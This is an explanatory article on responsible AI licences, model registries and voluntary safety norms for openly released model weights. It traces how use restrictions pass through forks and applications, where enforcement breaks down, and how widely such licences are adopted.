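# Responsible AI licences, model registries and voluntary norms for open model release, and whether they can be enforced

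## What happens when a model is released openly, and which norms are attached to it?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file can run or change the model without asking the developer. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known open-weight models. Companies such as Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, and customers send requests to those servers.

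A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up direct control over what other people do with them. Three kinds of norm are meant to compensate for this. Licences forbid certain uses, registries record who released what, and voluntary frameworks set out what a developer promises to do before releasing a model. Whether anyone can enforce these norms depends largely on what happens to the weights after release.

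Openly released models are now close behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the gap on its page *Open-weight models*, put the average lag at four months in May 2026, and the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months in October. In one of its tests, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Releasing weights also has benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Open release lets people without that money study such models, adapt them to neglected languages, and run them without sending sensitive data to anyone.

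### Levels of access

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divided it into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The table below follows a finer version used by Bengio and colleagues. The two models in its last row are examples from *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, where Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) rank them as more open than Llama 3.

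| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application, such as a chatbot | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Programming interface with fine-tuning | Also train a version for their own needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
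| Open weights | Download the model and run it on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download everything, within the limits of a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Download everything and use it for any purpose | Closest: OLMo (AI2), Pythia (EleutherAI) |

The largest step on this scale is making the weights available for download. Until then, every request passes through a computer that the developer or a partner runs, so the developer can log the request, refuse it, close the customer's account, or repair the model for everyone at once. After release, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Bengio and colleagues call open release irreversible because people who have saved the file still have it even if a website takes down its copy.

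### What a downloader can do with the file

The simplest use of an openly released model is to run it. Anyone whose computer has enough memory can do this without contacting the developer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the best systems.

A downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples so that its weights adjust to fit them. A hospital might do this with medical notes. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that taught a model to refuse harmful requests, and this is much easier with open weights than with a closed model.

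Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, which sacrifices some quality. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* encourages developers to publish quantised versions for people with limited computing power.

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. In the common LoRA method, the weights in one part of the model form a large grid of numbers, W, and the adapter supplies two thin grids, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA instead of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 adds only 65,536. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course page for beginners, recommends publishing the adapter by itself rather than a full copy of the model with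 the adapter merged into it. The adapter file then contains none of the original developer's weights, but it is useless without them.

Merging combines two or more models, which may have different licences. In the simplest case, two models share a design and each new weight is a weighted average of the old ones, α times the first model's weight plus (1 − α) times the second's. According to *Model Merging* (2026), people can do this on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics card, and about 30% of the models on one popular public leaderboard were merges.

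Each of these operations produces a derivative, a model made from another. The downloader can publish the derivative, or an unchanged copy of the original, under a new name. A fork is a copy or derivative that someone other than the original developer publishes and maintains.

Most of this publishing happens on model hubs, websites that host models for download. The largest hub, Hugging Face, reported in its autumn survey, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), that it had more than 3 million public models and that more than 170,000 models were derived from Qwen, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

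Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. One tree starts from an IBM Granite language model and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Only eighteen of these, five fine-tunes and thirteen compressed versions, come directly from IBM's model. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tunes. Developers in the open source community contributed many of the 146.

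Even this tree could be incomplete, because it relies on what uploaders declare. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that uploaders describe a model in a file with fields for its licence and its base model, the one it derives from. The hub uses these entries to display the licence and link the model to its parent. If the uploader of a derivative leaves the base-model field empty, it may look like a new model.

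### One model in four hands

In a hypothetical case, a company called Alder trains Heron, a language model with 30 billion weights. The company uploads Heron to a model hub under a licence that forbids using it for disinformation.

Bo, a hobbyist, finds Heron's style stiff. Bo downloads the model, fine-tunes it on informal conversations, compresses the result to 15 gigabytes and uploads it to the same hub under the name Heron-Casual. The conversations contain no refusals, and the new model refuses fewer requests than Heron. Bo fills in the licence and base-model fields.

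Cobalt, a small software firm, finds Heron-Casual in a search. It copies the file to its own server and uses the file to build a writing assistant for marketing staff. Nobody at Cobalt has visited Alder's page.

Dana, who has never heard of Heron, subscribes to the assistant and uses it to write three hundred comments against a housing plan, each in the voice of a different local resident.

| Person or firm | Role | What they do |
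|---|---|---|
| Alder | Developer | Trains Heron and publishes its weights |
| Bo | Fork author | Changes Heron and republishes it |
| Cobalt | Application builder | Runs Bo's version inside a product |
| Dana | End user | Uses the product |

Real chains look much like this. In the map by Srikumar and colleagues, from a 2024 workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI held with GitHub, Meta provides Llama, the research group LMSYS adapts it into a model named Vicuna, and other companies build applications for users. They also warn that the chain is not really linear. One firm can play several parts. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* gives the example of Cursor, a coding-tool company whose Composer model is a fine-tune of a large Chinese model, so Cursor plays the parts of both Bo and Cobalt. Dana could also skip Cobalt by downloading Heron-Casual to a laptop.

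Knowledge and responsibility are spread unevenly along the chain. Alder wrote the rule against disinformation but does not know that Dana exists. Cobalt can read Dana's requests but may not know the rule. The hub hosts both Heron and the fork, but it sees only downloads, not comments about housing. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish deliberate misuse from reckless use, which comes from carelessness or ignorance. Dana's conduct is misuse, while Bo's may be reckless use, and a rule that works on one of them may not work on the other.

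### Three kinds of norm

A licence is a permission with conditions, which apply to anyone who takes the file for as long as they use the model or pass it on. Many licences require little more than credit to the author. Others contain behavioural-use clauses, which forbid particular uses such as surveillance or disinformation. Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, are a family of licences with such clauses, and the OpenRAIL type otherwise allows free use, change and resale. The research project BigScience released BLOOM under the first OpenRAIL licence for a model. Some developers instead write their own licence and attach an acceptable use policy, a separate list of forbidden uses. Alder's licence applies first to Bo, who took the file from Alder. To reach Cobalt and Dana, it needs a flow-down clause, which obliges Bo to impose the same restrictions on Cobalt, and Cobalt on Dana.

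A model registry here means an official record of models and those responsible for them. (Engineers also use the term for a company's internal store of model versions.) Someone, most obviously the developer, must file an entry around the time of release. The entry is mainly for a public authority rather than for people who download the model. An entry for Heron might give Alder's name and the date of release. Whether Bo would also have to file one depends on how the rules define a new model. A hub's listing can look similar, but the uploader writes it and no authority backs it.

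A voluntary safety framework is a developer's published promise about the tests and safeguards that precede a release. It applies to the developer, before there is any file for Bo to download. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They add that most risk management of this kind remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that year, for example, it reported that it had fine-tuned its own model the way an attacker might and that the result stayed below its threshold for high capability. Other voluntary norms apply to more people. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) includes advice for the original developers and for those who adapt models, host them and build applications on them, which covers everyone in the example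 except Dana.

### Why a use restriction is not open source

People often describe any downloadable model as open source. The term has a narrower meaning, and Heron falls outside it.

The usual reference for what counts as open source is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), which explains ten conditions that a software licence must meet. The fifth forbids discrimination against any person or group. The sixth forbids limits on using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. A clause against disinformation, however sensible, breaks the sixth condition.

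Perens (1999), in *The Open Source Definition*, explained the reasoning with an example. The University of California, Berkeley, once released a program for designing electronics under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. Perens thought the sentiment laudable under apartheid, but the clause remained after apartheid ended, and people who had built on the program still had to pass the restriction on with their own versions. Perens wanted such arguments settled in Congress instead of in software licences, and wrote that a program should be equally available to an abortion clinic and to a group that opposes abortion.

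The Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI. Version 1.0 starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. These apply to weights as well as to whole systems. The definition also requires the training code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Alder restricts Heron's use and has published only its weights, so Heron does not meet the definition and still would not if Alder dropped the restriction.

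The definition of open source allows a licence to require that modified versions carry the same terms. Programmers call this copyleft, and a flow-down clause works in much the same way. So a responsible AI licence conflicts with the definition because of what it restricts, and it could pass its terms on to modified versions if the terms themselves were acceptable. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, agrees that they are not open source and prefers to call them "open". Developers disagree about whether the restrictions are worth losing the name "open source".

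### Four tests of enforceability

For a norm to be enforceable against someone like Dana, four things have to be true together. The examples all come from Heron's chain.

- Reach: the norm has to apply to the person whose conduct matters. Dana accepted Cobalt's terms of service and has never seen Alder's licence.
- Detection: somebody has to be able to discover the breach. If Dana runs Heron-Casual on a laptop, the requests never leave it.
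- Standing: there has to be someone who is both able and willing to act. (Lawyers use the word more narrowly, for the right to bring a case.) Alder might have a good claim against Bo and no wish to spend money pursuing a hobbyist.
- Remedy: the action has to change something. The hub can delete Bo's page while Cobalt goes on running the copy on its own server.

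## What does a responsible AI licence require, and how is it meant to bind derivatives?

Responsible AI Licences are meant to carry a developer's restrictions from Alder to Dana. Their drafters have revised the wording several times, partly because users and lawyers objected to it.

### From guidelines to licences

The RAIL Initiative began in 2019 as a campaign for use restrictions in AI licences and contracts. Its first licences covered source code and finished software, according to its article *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), first circulated in 2020, explained the reasoning behind such restrictions. Companies and public bodies had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody outside a company could make it follow them. Governments can enforce laws but are slow to pass them. A developer who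 feared misuse could hold a model back, as OpenAI at first did with GPT-2, but then other researchers could not build on it.

A licence looked like a compromise. Intellectual property law already allows an owner to attach conditions, and a developer can write them without anyone's approval. Contractor and colleagues also expected licences to have some effect even without lawsuits. Company lawyers routinely read a software licence before engineers use the software, and a company that finds a restriction will probably obey it to avoid an expensive case. This is plausible for a bank but much less so for a hobbyist like Bo.

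They drafted sample clauses to show that the idea was practical. Some turned ethical principles into duties. For example, a licensee who discovered that the technology was spreading propaganda would have to take countermeasures, including the use of human staff. Others addressed known weaknesses in a particular model. One would bar people from using a weather forecasting model outside the northeastern United States, because its training data came from there. Later licences are plainer. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) examines 77 clauses from seven of them and finds that nearly all simply prohibit a use, though some add exceptions.

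The idea moved from software to model weights in 2022. BigScience finished a licence for its language model BLOOM in May, released the model in July, and in August published a general version for any model, the BigScience OpenRAIL-M. Stability AI and the research group CompVis soon adapted this for their image generator, Stable Diffusion. The next big revision came in May 2023 with StarCoder, a code-writing model developed by BigCode. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow organised this collaboration, according to the OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools.

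### What the names mean

The RAIL Initiative defines a RAIL as a licence that restricts what people may do with the licensed material and requires anyone who passes the material on to include at least the same restrictions. A RAIL can be proprietary, and the licensor can charge for it. The prefix "Open" means that the material is free of charge and that recipients may license it, and anything they make from it, on any terms that include the same restrictions. A ResearchRAIL limits use to research.

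The letters at the end of a licence's name show what its restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application, M for a model and S for source code. A RAIL-MS, for example, restricts both a model and its source code. OpenRAIL-M, the type that matters most for open-weight models, is a free licence with restrictions on the model.

Many licences fit the description of a responsible AI licence without using the name. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its earlier Gemma models, pass both tests. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) treats every licence with behavioural-use clauses as a responsible AI licence.

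### Inside an OpenRAIL-M

BigScience's general licence (2022) is about five pages long. BigCode kept most of its structure but changed several clauses that affect how it would work in a dispute.

Each contributor gives the recipient a worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, change, sublicense and distribute the model. Each contributor also grants a patent licence, which ends if the recipient sues anyone for patent infringement over the model. Both licences are subject to the rest of the document.

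BigCode removed the word "irrevocable" and made compliance with the list of forbidden uses a condition of the grants. Breaking a promise is a breach of contract, but failing a condition may also end the permission itself, and further copying could then infringe copyright. BigCode wanted the licensor to have both possible claims, and declared the document both a licence and a contract. The copyright claim depends on whether copyright protects model weights, which is a separate legal question.

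The BigScience licence forbids thirteen uses, including breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassment, impersonation without consent, discrimination, medical advice, and fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. The BigCode licence adds a fourteenth, malware, which is an obvious risk for a model that writes code.

**The definition of a derivative** determines which models the restrictions cover. BigScience defines a derivative as any modification of the model, or any other model created by transferring patterns from the original's weights, activations or output so that the new model performs similarly. The second part covers distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If Bo had Heron write a million answers and trained a small new model on them, that model would be a derivative under the licence even though it contained none of Heron's weights.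 BigCode says in its list of common questions that compressed models, adapters and coding assistants built on StarCoder also count.

BigCode's licence omits the words about performing similarly, so its definition seems wider than BigScience's. Suppose Cobalt has the model write ten thousand product descriptions and uses them to train a small program that sorts products into categories. The sorter does nothing like what the original model does, so it probably falls outside BigScience's definition, but it may well fall inside BigCode's.

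Neither group claims to own what a model writes. Both nevertheless forbid people to use the output in ways that the licence rules out.

**The flow-down clause.** Under the BigScience licence, anyone who distributes the model or a derivative has to do five things:

- put the use restrictions into whatever agreement governs the model, as an "enforceable provision";
- tell the next users that the restrictions apply;
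- give recipients a copy of the licence;
- mark any files they have changed;
- keep the existing copyright and attribution notices.

Otherwise they may set their own terms. Bo could charge for Heron-Casual, or keep the training conversations secret. This is looser than copyleft, which normally requires the whole licence to apply to a modified program, but it is stricter about hosting. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence, a company that runs a modified program on its own server and hands out no copies does not have to pass on any terms. The BigScience licence counts hosting as distribution, so Cobalt cannot avoid the clause by keeping the file to itself.

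BigCode allows distributors to write their own restrictions if these are similar and "accomplish the same purpose". A company with standard contracts may, for example, put the restrictions in its product documentation and require customers to follow it. This is convenient for companies but makes compliance harder to check, because a search for the original wording will no longer find the restrictions. Small changes could also add up over several generations of derivatives. Two other duties limit these problems. Recipients must still get a copy of the original agreement, and anyone who shares a modified model must document it at least as well as the original.

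**Updates.** BigScience required users to make "reasonable efforts" to run the latest version of the model. The RAIL Initiative says the drafters meant this for emergencies, such as a serious fault that only a new version would fix. Users objected that it could oblige them to adopt every new version at their own expense, even a worse one. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher, proposed OpenRAIL++-M, a version of the licence without this duty. BigCode then left the duty out of both its interim licence, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, and its final one. As a result, a developer who repairs a dangerous fault in StarCoder has no contractual way to make users install the repair.

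**Remote restriction.** Both licences reserve a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise". BigCode explains that the model has no mechanism for remote restriction, and that the clause is useful only when the model runs behind a programming interface, where the host can revoke a customer's access key. Alder can't cut off Bo's access this way once Bo has the file.

Neither licence has a clause that lets the licensor terminate it because of misuse. The sample licence by Contractor and colleagues would have let the licensor terminate it, disable the software through built-in instructions, and demand that the licensee destroy every copy and certify this in writing. Google kept part of this idea for Gemma. It may terminate the agreement after any breach, and the other party must then delete all copies of the model and its derivatives, but Google would depend on that party to do so.

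### How the lists differ

Meta and Google set out their use restrictions in separate acceptable use policies, which their licences, such as Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, incorporate by reference. A separate policy is easier to change. Google reserves the right to update its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* from time to time, so the rules could become stricter after someone has built a product on the model. BigScience includes its list of restrictions in the licence itself, so a downloader can read the whole agreement once and rely on it.

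The table compares BigScience's list with Google's policy and with Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

| Subject | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 (Meta) | Gemma (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Verifiably false content meant to harm others | Creating or promoting disinformation | Content intended to misinform or mislead |
| Surveillance | No clause by that name | Espionage; collecting private information without a legal right | Tracking or monitoring people without their consent |
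| Military use | No clause | Forbidden, along with weapons and nuclear applications | No clause by that name |
| Malware | No clause (BigCode added one) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Medical advice | Forbidden | Forbidden if it amounts to unlicensed practice | Forbidden if it amounts to unlicensed practice |
| Sexual content for adults | No clause | No general ban | Forbidden, with exceptions such as art and education |
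| Removing safeguards | No clause | Forbidden if intentional | Forbidden to circumvent safety filters |

The companies' lists are longer than BigScience's and include a ban on removing safeguards, which BigScience's lacks. The ban applies to people who change a model as well as to those who use it. Someone who deliberately trains the refusals out of Llama 4 breaks Meta's policy before anyone has done harm with the result. The same person could do this to a model under the BigScience licence without breaking any of its thirteen restrictions, provided the purpose was lawful. Bo's case probably falls outside Meta's ban, which includes the word "intentionally", because the refusals disappeared as a side effect.

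A person with a good reason for a forbidden use can ask for an exception. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers, government agencies and others to submit such requests. The RAIL Initiative advises people who have fixed a model's limitation to ask the licensor for a separate licence.

Both companies have released newer open-weight models without such a list. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open source licence (*Gemma 4*, 2026), and Meta chose the same licence for a new model in August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The policies in the table apply to the companies' older models.

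### A ban on surveillance, passed from hand to hand

Suppose Alder uses the BigScience licence for Heron and adds Google's ban on tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Every morning, Dana now pastes a neighbour's social media posts into Cobalt's writing assistant and asks for a log of where the neighbour has been and with whom. The neighbour supports the housing plan and doesn't know about the log.

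Alder's licence binds Bo first, and it bars Bo from using Heron to track anyone. Alder could require people to accept the licence before they download Heron from the hub, as BigCode did with StarCoder. Heron-Casual is a derivative of Heron, so when Bo uploads it, Bo has to write the ban into its licence, tell downloaders about the ban and include a copy of Alder's licence.

Cobalt receives the file from Bo along with the ban. Its customers never receive the model, but hosting counts as distribution, so Cobalt must give them the same notice. BigCode considers a similar case, in which a company builds a coding assistant, and concludes that the restrictions belong in the product's terms of service. Cobalt would add the ban to its terms, and Dana would accept them when signing up.

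Dana's log then breaks Cobalt's terms, and Cobalt can close the account. On paper, Alder can also enforce its licence against Dana directly, because BigScience defines "You", the person the licence binds, as anyone who uses the model, even through an application such as a chatbot. But Dana has never seen Alder's licence, and a court might well decide that people cannot agree to terms they had no chance to read.

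The plan works only if each party passes the ban on to the next. If Bo leaves it out, Cobalt may never learn of it, and Dana breaks no term that Dana accepted. Alder could complain to Bo, who broke the licence, but only Cobalt can close Dana's account.

### Precise and vague wording

The BigScience clause on disinformation is hard to apply to Dana's three hundred comments against the housing plan, even though it seems intended for such cases. It covers "verifiably false" content spread "with the purpose of harming others". An opinion about a housing plan is not verifiably false, even when the resident named as its author did not write it. Dana could also claim, perhaps sincerely, that the purpose was to protect the neighbourhood.

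Another clause clearly applies to Dana. It forbids publishing machine-generated content without a clear statement that a machine produced it. Anyone who can show that Heron-Casual wrote the comments only has to check whether they carry that statement. The Stable Diffusion licence would not have covered this case because, according to the RAIL Initiative, its drafters deleted this clause and the one on impersonation.

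A clause can also be clear and still forbid too much. BigScience's ban on medical advice has no exception, so on its face it would stop a hospital from testing a model as an aid for its doctors. BigCode limited the ban to advice meant to replace a professional's. BigScience also forbade generating information for use in the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. It gives the example of predicting who will commit fraud, but the words would also seem to cover a charity that uses the model to translate an asylum seeker's letter. BigCode's version would allow the translation because it forbids only fully automated decisions in those fields.

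The clauses on discrimination show how such narrowing can weaken a licence. BigScience forbade any use that is intended to discriminate, or "has the effect of" discriminating, against people with legally protected characteristics. A company that screened job applicants with the model could break this clause without knowing it. BigCode forbade only intentional discrimination. That is fairer to careless users, but a licensor has to prove what the company meant to do, and most discrimination by software is probably unintended, so the clause would not cover it.

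Contractor and colleagues illustrate the danger of vague terms with a well-known software licence that requires people to use the program "for Good, not Evil". They remark that most users can persuade themselves that they comply. BigCode answers critics of its own wording by saying that broad restrictions are hard to interpret, while narrow ones miss harmful cases. It admits that its list does not cover every possible harm and invites comments. This is a reasonable defence of the general approach, but it gives little help to a user who needs to know whether a particular product is allowed.

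### Who may enforce the terms?

Mitchell (2023), a lawyer who writes about software licences, raised a more basic objection in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. Mitchell was less worried about the list of forbidden uses than about the clauses that are supposed to pass those restrictions downstream.

The BigScience licence requires a distributor to include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision by You". This can mean that the distributor must be able to enforce the restrictions, or only that it must include them. Mitchell imagines a company that improves a BigScience model and a stranger who uses the improved version to harass someone. Mitchell could not tell from the licence whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or whether BigScience could sue the company if the company did nothing.

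The licence also obliges distributors to "require" their users to comply. Mitchell would have written that users must *agree* to comply, because lawyers read "agree" as the sign of a contract. "Require" might mean anything from adding a line to the terms of service to suing every offender.

Mitchell thought a stronger licence could oblige distributors to enforce their terms and report suspected violations to the original developer, and could give victims of misuse a right to sue. Such a licence might deter more people even if nobody ever went to court, because it would be clearer who could enforce it.

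BigCode's licence, published a little over three months later, closes one of these gaps. The paragraph that each party must pass on now includes the words "You agree", so Cobalt's customers would have to agree to the restrictions. The larger problem of enforcement remains, because nothing in the text obliges Bo to act against Cobalt or gives Dana's neighbour a claim against anyone. Each person in the chain has to pass on the restrictions but can decide whether to enforce them.

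### Many versions of the same licence

Another objection is that if every developer writes a slightly different list of restrictions, users cannot know what they are allowed to do without reading each one. Contractor and colleagues foresaw this in their original paper and hoped that a few standard licences would prevail, as happened with open source software.

By 2024 this had not happened. McDuff and colleagues sorted the 77 clauses they read into 22 types. Almost all of the seven licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but they differed on health and military uses. A few prohibited military surveillance, or real-time biometric identification by police in public places. The researchers also interviewed four developers who had released work under such licences. One worked in robotics and needed a clause about physical destruction, which licences for language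 models lacked. Another said their team lacked the expertise and resources to draft a licence.

McDuff and colleagues proposed "standardized customization", in which developers choose their restrictions from a common set of clauses. They designed a licence generator on this principle and put it online in March 2024. A developer first chooses a licence type (RAIL, OpenRAIL or ResearchRAIL) and then specifies whether it covers a model, source code, an application or some combination. Ten clauses are mandatory, and the developer can add any of fifteen others. Each finished licence has its own identification number and a record of the template version it was made from.

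In a later study, McDuff and colleagues (2025) counted 308 licences created with the tool over fourteen months, excluding obvious tests. ResearchRAIL was the most popular type. More than half of the licences covered models, and nearly half covered source code. The source code figure surprised the researchers because developers had mostly applied such restrictions to models and their end uses. People chose more restrictions for models than for code.

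Clauses on deliberate deception, breaking the law and malware were the most common, and clauses on activities that risk death or injury were the least common. McDuff and colleagues suggest that this was because developers found it hard to imagine a text generator physically hurting anyone, not because they considered such harm less serious.

Mandatory clauses appear in every licence automatically, so only the optional ones show what users preferred. About half of the users customised their clauses, so the default list strongly influenced the result. The researchers also counted generated licences rather than released models. They name some real projects that used a generated licence, including vision models for maritime settings and software for autonomous driving, but some of the 308 may never have been attached to anything.

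Licences written without the generator still vary in wording. The same team compared the clauses of well-known licences by counting shared two-word sequences, and found that most licences had an overlap of at least 10% with at least one other. They read this as a sign of convergence. Ten percent is a small overlap, but licences can have the same aim in different words. For example, BigScience forbids people to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while Meta's policy covers harassment, abuse, threats and bullying.

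The variants are more often inconvenient than incompatible, because their lists of prohibitions can be added together. If Bo merged a model under the BigScience licence with an older Gemma model, both Bo and Cobalt could comply by obeying both lists. McDuff and colleagues expect that the stricter set will usually govern such a combination. Each merge adds restrictions, and somebody has to keep track of them. A ResearchRAIL creates a harder problem, because one research-only component would make the whole merged model unusable for Cobalt's business.

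The IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, has tried to reduce the variety with standard 2840 on responsible AI licensing, which it worked on with the RAIL Initiative. McDuff and colleagues expect the standard to make licences more coherent, which would also make them easier to find and count. It is therefore mainly useful to people who draft or study licences. Like other standards of this kind, it is voluntary. It does not bind Bo or Cobalt, who owe only what their licence requires, and it does not give Alder any new way to discover a breach.

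### The conflict with the GPL

The GPL lets people change and share a program on condition that they add no further restrictions, such as a ban on using it for surveillance. Contractor and colleagues concede that developers therefore cannot put a responsible AI licence on software that contains someone else's GPL code. Apache 2.0, by contrast, allows people to add new terms to their own versions.

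The usual solution is to license the weights and the code separately. BigScience left BLOOM's source code under its existing open source terms, and BigCode released its code under Apache 2.0 but restricted the model. This works well for most language models, because the weights are a separate file that many programs can run. It doesn't help developers who want to restrict the code itself, as nearly half of the generator's users did. These developers have to check every component they borrowed, and McDuff and colleagues propose a scanning tool to automate this.

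Bo also cannot release Heron-Casual under the GPL or Apache 2.0 alone, because neither contains Alder's restrictions. The RAIL Initiative warns developers about this conflict when they consider moving an existing model from an open source licence to an OpenRAIL. Some users may stop using the model, or stay with an older version that they received under the earlier terms.

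## How widely are responsible AI licences used, and why do some developers avoid them?

Responsible AI licences spread quickly at first. In September 2022, soon after the release of Stable Diffusion, 209 model repositories (each the page and files for one model) on Hugging Face had one. By January 2024, 41,700 did. The number has continued to grow, but most developers who choose a licence choose an ordinary open source one, and several well-known companies have dropped restrictions they used to impose.

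### Counting models

The table combines counts by McDuff and colleagues (2024) and McDuff and colleagues (2025).

| Date | Repositories with a responsible AI licence | Share of repositories with any licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% of 174,163 |
| May 2025 | About 79,000 | 12.1% of about 650,000 |

The 2025 study in the last row covered 1.7 million repositories. About 650,000 had a licence, and more than 60% had none. The study reports that 12.1% had responsible AI licences and 61.5% had open source ones. These must be percentages of the 650,000, because 61.5% of 1.7 million is more than a million. This gives the figure of about 79,000 repositories with responsible AI licences, which is less than 5% of all 1.7 million.

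The number of repositories with these licences nearly doubled in sixteen months, but their share halved. Only about 8% of the roughly 476,000 licensed repositories that Hugging Face gained in that time had a responsible AI licence. The two studies used slightly different categories, as the 2024 figure leaves out 3,566 repositories under Meta's Llama 2 licence, while the later paper counts such licences. Adding those repositories to the earlier figure would make the fall in share slightly steeper.

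Much of the early growth came from one model, Stable Diffusion. McDuff and colleagues cite it as the reason text-to-image models were the most common type under these licences in January 2024. Hobbyists published thousands of variations on it, and the flow-down clause in its licence required them to keep the restrictions. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many developers chose such a licence for themselves.

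### Counting downloads

Counting repositories gives a rarely used model the same weight as a popular one. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, instead used Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Models whose licences include an acceptable use policy fell from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. Models with unrestricted licences made up 54.1% in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025.

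The yearly figures show no shift from unrestricted licences to acceptable use policies after 2023, although the caption to one chart describes unrestricted licences as declining and being replaced mainly by such policies. The caption may be accurate for the whole period since 2020, when hardly any model had an acceptable use policy. Models with no documented licence did gain share in 2025, reaching 31.2% of downloads.

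The share of models with use restrictions can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by repositories or by downloads. Suppose a text classifier under Apache 2.0 has one repository and a million downloads, while an image generator under an OpenRAIL licence has 1,000 style adapters with 200 downloads each. Nearly all the repositories would have use restrictions, but they would account for only a sixth of the downloads. Real downloads are also spread very unevenly across repositories. Longpre and colleagues left out every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than a million repositories but only 2.4% of downloads.

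Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use. They can overstate it, because some software downloads the same old model automatically whenever its developers run their tests. They can also understate it, because one download may serve thousands of customers. If Cobalt downloads Heron-Casual once, that counts as one download however many people use Cobalt's writing assistant.

In January 2024, RAIL licences ranked second by number of repositories but fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences. In 2025, excluding models without a licence, restricted models had a larger share of downloads than of repositories, at about 14% and 12% respectively. This is probably because the 2025 figures include Llama and similar models, which have fewer repositories than Stable Diffusion's descendants but many more users per repository.

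### Signs from 2026

*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang et al., 2026), a more recent but narrower source of evidence, found that AI-specific licences were still prevalent on Hugging Face. OpenRAIL licences were most common among language models and models that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images.

The largest developers have been moving away from restrictive terms. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that Google put Gemma 2's code under Apache 2.0 but kept its own terms for the weights. Gemma 4 and Meta's Muse Glimmer no longer have such terms. *One Offset, Many Models* (November 2026) lists base models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families and a dozen small models from other developers, all under Apache 2.0, plus one more small model under the equally permissive MIT licence. The small models may have permissive licences because people who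 build on an unrestricted model have no restrictions to pass on, though the list is short and covers only one specialised kind of model.

As a compromise, the developers of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, release the weights under Apache 2.0 but keep a separate acceptable use policy. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), people who download the model from Hugging Face must first agree to the policy, and the site records that they did. The developers do not claim that this is legally sufficient. Someone who gets the weights from another user has not agreed to the policy, and Apache 2.0 does not require the person sharing them to pass it on.

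### Developers who dropped their restrictions

The four developers McDuff and colleagues interviewed for the 2024 study chose use restrictions because they wanted to share their work but worried about what people might do with it. Developers who abandoned restrictions have given more practical reasons.

DeepSeek released the code of its V2 and V3 models under the MIT licence but put the weights under its own licence, which listed forbidden uses. This raised enough questions that DeepSeek published a page answering them. In January 2025 it released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence alone. DeepSeek said in the release note, quoted in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *DeepSeek-R1*, that the change was for "clear open access". It later released a version of V3 under the MIT licence too.

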